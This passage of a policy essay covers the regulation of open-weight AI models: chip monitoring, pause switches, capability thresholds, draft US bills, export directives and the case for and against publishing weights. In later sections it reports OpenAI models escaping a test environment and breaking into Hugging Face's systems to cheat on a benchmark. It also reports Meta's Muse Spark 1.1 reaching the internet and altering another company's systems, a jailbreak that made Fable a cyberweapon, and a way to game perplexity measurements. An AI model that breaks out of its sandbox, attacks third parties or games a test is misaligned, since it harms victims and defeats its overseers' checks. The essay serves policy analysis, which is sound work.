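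To enforce these limits, the coalition would trace new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Owners would move the chips into monitored buildings, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access and could check whether a chip was training a new model or running an old one. Tamper-resistant controls on the chips could later replace some of the inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. A small unmonitored group running 16 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed could pass the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24.

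The treaty does not depend on a kill switch inside the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors but only four included kill switches. They point out that once chips are in known buildings, inspectors can cut the electricity. This is possible now, whereas the kill switch is years away. The kill switch is more useful for stolen or moved chips, and for owners whose government would refuse to cut their power.

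Scher and colleagues would also ban some research. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a fixed limit on training soon permits dangerous models, and eventually consumer computers become dangerous too. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, and suggests that the ban might have to cover methods for training on scattered machines, which would undermine chip monitoring.

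The draft treaty would let people keep running existing models, and its ban on large training runs is partly meant to make this possible. It would also allow further training of models made before the treaty, up to 10^23 FLOP, and would require no approval below 10^22. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on 24 billion tokens, or well over 100,000 books. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, so the treaty would leave anyone who has the weights free to do it.

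Scher and colleagues argue that the world should act before dangerous models exist. If running a trained model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. For a model with open weights, the deadline for acting is effectively the day the weights are published, which has already passed for Kimi K3.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

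The MIRI researchers acknowledged in 2025 that governments had no political will for such a treaty. Since then, support for preparing some kind of slowdown has grown inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand of their employees published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI may soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development done by AI.

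The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The website listed 1,171 names at one point, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), counted 1,224 a day after publication. One tally on the first evening found that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Though these shares are small, the signatories include many of the most senior researchers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

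The employees asked for the ability to slow AI development later, but did not call for a pause. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) blurred this distinction by reporting that they had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly reported that they wanted tools to use if a slowdown became necessary. Mowshowitz thinks the distinction was essential to the statement's success, because people could sign it without agreeing on how great the danger is or when to act. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the statement played down the danger, and doubted that "security measures" would be much use against machines that improve themselves.

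In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further, saying that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The same month, a letter from the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called on the companies to agree at once on a framework for pacing, without waiting for the federal government (New York State Assembly, 2026).

The July statement does not mention chips or any other mechanism. A soft pause and a treaty with inspectors are two tools that might satisfy its request. Either would mainly affect models that companies have not yet built, which are the ones that worried the signatories.

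### Central control, abuse and sabotage

The most common objection to all these schemes is that they give somebody too much power. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remotely disabling chips is political, because whoever could do it would have leverage over every country that imports them. At present, the United States would hold most of that leverage. He also warns that established companies might use controls on compute to suppress competitors and academic research.

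Buterin proposes making the switch too blunt to use against particular targets. If each chip had its own licence, a government could punish a critic or a rival country by letting their licences lapse, but with signatures shared by all chips, it would have to shut down its friends and its own companies as well. This would make the switch hard to abuse but also hard to use, since nobody is likely to turn off most of the world's AI to stop one criminal with a downloaded model.

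Petrie and colleagues prefer to limit the damage an abuser could do. They would require several major states to approve any change in the rules, and would guarantee every chip a permanent minimum set of permitted uses, which they compare to a bill of rights. For example, small clusters might always be allowed to run, as might particular models that the authorities had signed as safe. This would protect ordinary holders of open weights from an arbitrary shutdown, but nobody could reliably withdraw the permission if one of those models later turned out to be dangerous.

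Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help an authoritarian government, since it centralises chips and tracks researchers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people permanent control of the world. This is a strong argument for justifying these powers to those who expect superintelligence soon, but a much weaker one for those mainly worried about the misuse of today's models.

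A pause switch could also be sabotaged. A thief who copied the signing keys could keep chips running through a pause, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends storing encrypted backups in several countries and requiring several parties to sign. He also suggests making licences last for days, to leave time to deliver new ones by satellite or courier if the network fails. Buterin's scheme would recover from a network failure more easily, because every chip needs the same few hundred characters, which someone could read out over the radio. A hostile state might instead tamper with the chips' design or the factory. Ansari considers this more serious than attacks on individual chips, which are too laborious to repeat thousands of times. Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the design.

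Requiring all three signatures protects well against theft, since a thief would need three keys, but it makes an accidental shutdown more likely. Suppose each body has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to sign in any given week, whether from a cyberattack, a strike or a political quarrel. If all three must sign, the chance of at least one unplanned shutdown in a year is about 1 in 7. If any two are enough, it falls to about 1 in 6,000. But two of the bodies could then keep every chip running over the objections of the third, even if the third was the one without military ties.

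## The case for acting when a model crosses a capability threshold

Under a capability threshold, developers would test each model before release and restrict it only if it had a dangerous ability. Everyone could go on publishing and downloading the rest, whereas a soft pause would stop most of the world's AI chips to deal with a few dangerous models. For people who want most weights to stay open, a threshold is probably the most attractive of the three substitutes, because nobody would lose access to a model without evidence that it was dangerous.

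### How an if-then rule works

An if-then rule has four parts: a dangerous ability, a test for it, a result that counts as too high, and an action, fixed in advance, that must follow when a model reaches that result. Suppose the ability is helping amateurs make a dangerous virus. Testers could give the same planning tasks to two groups of biology students, only one of which may use the model. If 10 percent succeed without the model and more than 30 percent succeed with it, the developer may not publish the weights. If only 12 percent succeed with it, the developer can publish them the same day.

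Deciding the response in advance matters because a developer that has just spent heavily on training has a strong incentive to interpret a bad test result favorably. It also helps people who disagree about the danger to agree on a rule, because someone who doubts that any model will ever reach the threshold gives up very little by accepting the rule.

The response to a model crossing the threshold depends on whether its weights are open. The developer of a closed model can add filters, check its customers' identities and keep selling. Those measures would not work once the weights were published, so a developer that wants to publish them has to delay, cancel, or first try to remove the dangerous skill, as Moonshot says it partly did with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers therefore often still withhold the weights of models that cross the threshold. The threshold replaces withholding only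 for models below it, which may be nearly all of them.

### Lines drawn by cost, compute and ability

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on things that are easier to measure than capability. California's SB 1047, for example, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Buterin considered these figures overfitted, or too closely matched to the technology of their day. DeepSeek's V3 cost roughly a seventeenth of the $100 million threshold to train.

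Cost and compute do have advantages as thresholds. A company knows before training begins whether the law will apply to it, and a university knows it can ignore the law. Nobody has to design a test or argue about what the score means. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin praises the bill because tying its coverage to investment confines it to a handful of companies and spares start-ups.

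The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 percent of that. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, then in about three years an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take only about as many as R1 did. The bill would then miss new models as capable as the ones it now covers.

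A regulator could fix this by lowering the number, but the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows the regulator only to raise it. The same clause requires the regulator to choose the number that best captures dangerous models and to take better algorithms into account. If better algorithms meant the number should be lower, Congress would have to pass another law.

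A compute threshold is especially likely to miss open-weight models, because the Chinese laboratories that publish most of the best ones are short of chips and so have a reason to train efficiently. Distillation further reduces the compute they need.

Measured ability avoids these problems because a test gives the same result however little the developer spent on training. But somebody has to run the test, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to elicit the ability. For open weights, they should also test the model with its refusals removed, since some people who have the weights will run it that way. A reasonable compromise is to require testing for models trained above a compute threshold and base any further action on the results. This works only if the threshold is low enough to include the dangerous models and smaller developers can afford the test.

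### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Dario Amodei has made a prominent argument for testing open-weight models instead of banning them. In a statement Anthropic published when Moonshot released Kimi K3, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they cost nothing beyond the compute to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States does and use it for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the weights are open. He thinks the worst model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

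His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may well be riskier for these threats, but that banning American companies from using them would not help.

Controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation mainly address the first fear. For the second, Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the idea is close to a consensus, and points to recent moves by the Trump administration and proposals from industry. He writes that whether open models are more dangerous, and whether developers can reduce the danger, "should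 emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He cites modular training, researched by Anthropic and the company AE Studio, as one promising way to make open models safer.

Amodei admits that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so "even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. An American testing law would have done little about Kimi K3, because its developer, Moonshot, is in Beijing and could have ignored the law. Cooperation on biology might also not extend to hacking, which governments routinely do to each other.

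Nvidia, Microsoft and the other companies that signed the letter defending open weights claimed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while the defence would take years even if everything went well. He compares that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. He would rather test such claims than assume them, although a test can measure only what the model adds to an attack, not how quickly a country would distribute a vaccine.

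The same test would affect open and closed developers differently. A closed developer whose model fails can add safeguards and try again, whereas an open developer has to change what the model knows. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit commercially from a rule that looks neutral. That doesn't make the rule wrong, because the difference arises from the ability of anyone who has the weights to remove safeguards. But Amodei's statement leaves out what should happen to an open model that fails.

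### Four American drafts

By early December 2026, American lawmakers had several proposals to choose from. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October.

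| Draft | Threshold | Tester | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Training above 10^26 operations; to block, an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Licensed private verifiers, for the very largest developers only | The Commerce Secretary issues an order, which the developer can then challenge |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Safety standards that the government would set for frontier models | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency orders |
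| MONITOR Act | Advanced models need approval | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Registered private evaluators, who certify themselves | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |

Anthropic's draft and FRONTIER use the same figures, and both follow Californian law. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked the draft for implying that 49 deaths and 999 million dollars of damage would apparently be fine. The figures are thresholds of harm rather than ability, so even after a tester finds out whether a model writes working attack code, someone must still judge whether the attacks would cause 100 million dollars of damage or 10 billion.

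Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also write and follow a safety framework that covers their risk thresholds, how they test for them, and how they decide whether to deploy a model. This is an if-then rule, but each company chooses its own thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from the regulator.

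Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must hire a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that there are about five. A start-up such as Moonshot would probably escape this duty however capable its model was. The verifier judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, which is a much looser standard than a fixed score. The bill contains no detailed technical standards, so verifiers can update their methods as models change. Policy Gradients, a policy publication that supports the bill, likes this flexibility. This flexibility answers Buterin's complaint about overfitting better than the compute threshold does.

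According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use with a provisional order of up to 45 days, followed by a final order of up to 90 days. Renewing the final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to 10 million dollars a day. A few months might be enough to repair some vulnerable software, but Amodei expects a defence against a new virus to take years.

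The July text neither bans open weights nor exempts them. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers putting the weights on Hugging Face. It also lists releasing the weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that may require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would also have to publish a new transparency report, but could wait until the release to do so. Outsiders might therefore first read about the risks on the day anyone could download the model.

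Two of the bill's definitions could matter a great deal for open models. The bill doesn't count information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a broad, general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore defend its model by showing that a textbook gives the same help, but apparently not by showing that a rival's model does. The bill also defines "imminent" risk as present or impending. If a developer is about to publish a model that someone might use in an attack a year later, the Secretary could argue that the risk is present even though the attack is not, and the developer would presumably argue that the risk is not present either.

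Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would have to meet federal safety standards and would be liable for some unintended actions of their models. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and the bill as a minimum that states could add to.

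Testing before internal use is valuable for open weights because the developer may still be deciding whether to publish. But most of the bill would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro came out less than four months apart, so developers could publish several generations of models before testing began. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but the Secretary would have to use it without the new testing system.

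**The MONITOR Act.** In September, Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress should require independent monitors inside AI companies. The bill he introduced on 3 December goes further and would require a licence for each advanced model before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

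Under a licence such as MONITOR's, a developer must wait for an official's approval before publishing, whereas under FRONTIER or Anthropic's draft it may publish unless an official acts in time. Delay usually costs a closed developer some revenue. The choice between these rules matters more for open weights, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken refusal, cannot be corrected later. The drawback of a licence is that slow officials could hold up a harmless model, and a small open developer could bear the wait less easily than Google.

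Hashim and colleagues do not describe a separate rule for open weights in SAFE or MONITOR. Both bills would presumably treat publishing weights as a form of release. Evaluators would still need to count the developer's loss of control over the weights as part of the risk, because a model that is safe enough to offer through a monitored service may not be safe enough to download.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill sets out the response that was missing from Amodei's statement. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The Commerce Department would then have to petition a federal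 court in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft bill would not require evaluators to have a licence or meet any particular standard of work. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who was "viscerally angry" about the draft, points out that it does not tell the court to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead.

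Calvin also thinks the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop than under existing law, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state safety laws and never let the Commerce Department set its own standards, so stronger rules would have to come from Congress. Hashim did find some improvements on FRONTIER, including provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that do AI research.

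Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. Hashim says a capricious executive branch has targeted the company, and Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that it worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. Supporters of open weights might share that fear. An administration that wanted to protect American companies could call a cheap Chinese model dangerous, and a court would at least ask for evidence.

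But going to court first works poorly when the developer is about to publish weights. FRONTIER would let the Secretary act first and hold the hearing afterwards, so the weights would stay private during the argument. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could publish them before the judge ruled, unless the judge moved quickly, and the order would then come too late. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

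Anthropic's draft also looks dated beside the December bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden them, as would a bill that Senate leaders were negotiating in September. The September bill would also have imposed a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed mainly over who should run the safety tests.

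### Perplexity as a yardstick

The SAFE AI Act would also let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models improve. To enforce this limit, the agency would need a way to measure general ability. OpenAI has suggested one for limits of its own. On 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits, rising over time, on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

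Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n tokens that actually came, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gave the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity, and a model would need further safeguards to go below it.

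The measure takes little computation and gives a continuous scale instead of a pass or a fail. A company can track it during training, well before a finished model goes through tests for particular dangers. It also doesn't depend on the price of chips or the efficiency of algorithms, which were the weak points of SB 1047. Anyone with a model's weights can calculate it, so outsiders could check an open model from an uncooperative country, but only after its release.

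Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

A developer could game a perplexity measurement by flattening its model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 every time, so that its perplexity is about 1.1. Lowering that probability to 0.6 raises the perplexity to about 1.7, which makes the model look much weaker to the regulator. But if the right token is still the model's first choice, an attacker who always takes the first choice gets the same text as before. Testers could detect and reverse this trick, but a developer could also leave the kind of text that the regulator uses for the measurement out of the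 training data, which would be harder to prove.

Kaplan also warned that the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model better at writing software without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity is therefore a doubtful threshold, particularly for open weights. A developer could stay within the limit, train the model hard on finding software flaws, and publish it, so a regulator concerned about hacking would still have to test models for that ability.

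## The opposing cases: withhold dangerous weights, or leave release free

Liability, pause switches and capability thresholds have critics on both sides. Some people think developers must withhold the most dangerous weights, because anyone with a copy can escape every later control. Others think developers should stay free to release weights, or that restrictions can wait until an open model has caused a serious incident.

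### The argument for withholding

Every control that acts after release depends on something an attacker may be able to avoid. Victims can sue only someone they can find, a pause switch works only on chips that contain one, and a filter works only if someone other than the attacker runs the model. An attacker with a private copy and enough ordinary hardware could escape all three, so the last reliable time to act would be before the weights are published.

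Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimated the harm from publishing a model that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks such a model would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points, which implies more than 30,000 expected deaths a year. His overall estimate, which he calls very uncertain, is about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models have this ability. At $1 million to $10 million a life, the harm is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights are that large.

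Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that publishing such a model would probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, and thinks open models reduce it because outside researchers can study and retrain them and because the public learns what AI can do. He expects open release to become harmful overall once models can speed up AI research considerably (he suggests 1.5 times faster progress in algorithms) or can copy themselves and survive without human help. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is still true, developers could withhold their largest models without hindering safety research much.

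Few people campaign openly for withholding, and Greenblatt advises against it because open weights are popular and opposing them would take a lot of effort. One exception is Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that the government should test open models and outlaw those that fail, though he calls a ban on all of them a terrible idea. He objects that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open models. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the model's successor, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt it from testing.

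The usual objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, while criminals abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy replies that criminals must get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that the American companies providing these services would have to obey a ban. Laws against child pornography and copyright infringement don't stop every offender either, but governments still enforce them. This is a good reply for a model that few people have downloaded. But a ban on a popular model like Kimi K3, which fits on one hard drive, would come too late to keep it from determined criminals, although it could still make the model unattractive to ordinary companies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks export controls can work after release only at the right chokepoints.

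MacCarthy would require foreign developers to pass the tests before they could access the American market, and he hopes for cooperation with China. A developer that gives its weights away has less to lose from exclusion than one that sells a service, so cooperation would probably matter more than the market restriction.

Some researchers prefer a middle course. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on a model's assessed risk and demonstrated safety. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a similar proposal and suggests that only verified users might receive the weights of some future models. Limiting access this way would preserve much of the value for research, but any verified user could defeat the restriction by leaking the weights once.

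### Export licences and the June directive

The United States already requires a licence to export some technologies. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended this requirement to model weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule covered closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open models because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of publishing their weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The open weight paradox*.

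The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which nobody ever enforced. It formally dropped the rule on 19 November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also tightened controls on chips and on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* explains that the change removed the export category for model weights.

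The government used export law to take two closed models off the market. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without a licence. Mythos was available only to selected organisations, and Fable was a public version with more safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

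The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyberweapon. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about.

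On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a group of trusted American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic announced that Fable would return too. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly rejected mandatory licensing of new models. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that this rejection means nothing if officials can impose severe restrictions afterwards whenever they become alarmed.

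The directive's legal basis was doubtful because Anthropic's customers never received the weights. For years, the Commerce Department had told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

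Export law fits the weights themselves much better, since anyone who receives them has the technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations exempt software already widely available, which would presumably help anyone sharing an open model. The government's legal position is therefore probably strongest before publication, when withholding is also most effective.

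Anthropic could comply with the directive within hours only because it had never published the weights. People who favour withholding weights can cite this as evidence that withholding works. Their opponents can point out that the government used its power suddenly, without published standards, and against a company it was already fighting in court.

### Whether weights are speech

A law that required permission to publish weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. In the 1990s, the State Department refused to let the doctoral student Daniel Bernstein publish an encryption program and a paper about it. He sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. Two other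 appeals courts have since agreed that source code can be speech. One of them still upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas in it.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code. Programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, but even experts can't read billions of numbers, and people mainly use weights to make a computer do something. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor, who observed that handing someone a padlock is the best way to teach them how it works, but that this doesn't make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as when someone publishes weights to protest regulation or when a restriction stops people from using a model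 at all.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, takes the opposite view. It responded to the June directive by arguing that "code is speech" and that restricting AI models raises the same constitutional problems as restricting encryption did. It accepts that real dangers may justify limited rules if they are rational and evenhanded. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way.

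Rozenshtein's argument is convincing for the many people who download weights to run the model, but less so for researchers who publish and study weights to learn how models work, because they use weights to exchange scientific knowledge. Even if courts decide that weights are speech, the DVD case suggests they could uphold a narrow law against publishing models with proven dangerous abilities. A ban on all open models would be much harder to defend.

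### The letter in defence of open weights

The companies that want to keep release free made their case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), a letter dated 24 July. The first 25 signatories included NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the security company CrowdStrike. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft organised the letter and that it had 235 signatories by 2 August.

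Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, while Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to models that only it controls. But Google and OpenAI signed even though they also sell mostly closed models, so commercial interest cannot explain all the signatures.

The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. They still oppose prohibition, partly because openness lets many people inspect a model. Outsiders can test an open model as hard as they like and develop safeguards for it, but they rely largely on the developer of a closed model to find its flaws. The signatories compare this with open-source software, which supports most of the internet and has become more secure because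 many programmers have found and fixed its flaws.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* objects to this comparison because users of an open model can easily remove its safeguards. Software and models also differ in whom a flaw harms. Someone who runs an outdated web server mostly endangers their own website, so they have good reason to update it. If researchers discover that a model will help people make a virus, a terrorist has good reason to keep the old version. Inspection therefore helps the developer improve the next model and warns everyone else about this one, but it doesn't make existing copies safe.

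The signatories' economic argument is stronger. Start-ups, universities and hospitals can adapt an open model to their needs without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that anyone can build a "harness" for an open model, the software around it that turns it into, say, a coding assistant. These benefits already exist, whereas a catastrophe caused by an open model is still a forecast. But most of these benefits come from models that nobody proposes to withhold, so they are little help in deciding whether to publish the few that could help someone start a pandemic.

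The signatories also warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The June directive had just shown this, when one letter from the Commerce Department cut off every company that used Fable 5. A company running its own copy of an open model would have carried on as usual. Critics of open weights worry about this independence because a criminal running a copy couldn't be cut off either.

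### How Hugging Face investigated its own break-in

Amodei doubts that broad access favours defenders, but supporters of open weights can point to a recent case in which it did. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with AI, commercial closed models refused because of security concerns, Axios reports, so it used open models that it could run itself. Nvidia argues that defenders who can't run advanced AI on their own machines are at a disadvantage when they most need speed. The Washington Examiner's *The 'dangerous' AI models are the ones saving us* also cites the break-in as a reason not to limit open models.

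The case is embarrassing for closed developers, since one company's closed models carried out the attack and the safeguards on other closed models hindered the response. Developers could reduce that hindrance by giving trusted defenders models with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But a victim without such access might have to apply for it in the middle of an attack, when an open model would already be available. The open models that Hugging Face used were good enough for the response, though they were not the most capable available. The incident is therefore a strong argument for keeping existing open models available, but a weaker one for publishing every future model regardless of what it can do.

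Some opponents of restriction think it would fail. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that export controls will not keep frontier AI from spreading. If this is right and developers elsewhere kept publishing their weights, American companies that withheld theirs would give up the benefits of openness without preventing the harm. Greenblatt's estimate would then overstate what any one company could achieve by withholding a model, because attackers could soon use another developer's.

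### Alexander's argument for waiting

Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, expects governments to ban open weights eventually but sees no need to press for a ban now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he argues that people hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, after one happens. Campaigning for precautions is therefore slow and unpopular, and he thinks it is worth the effort only when waiting for the first serious incident would be too late.

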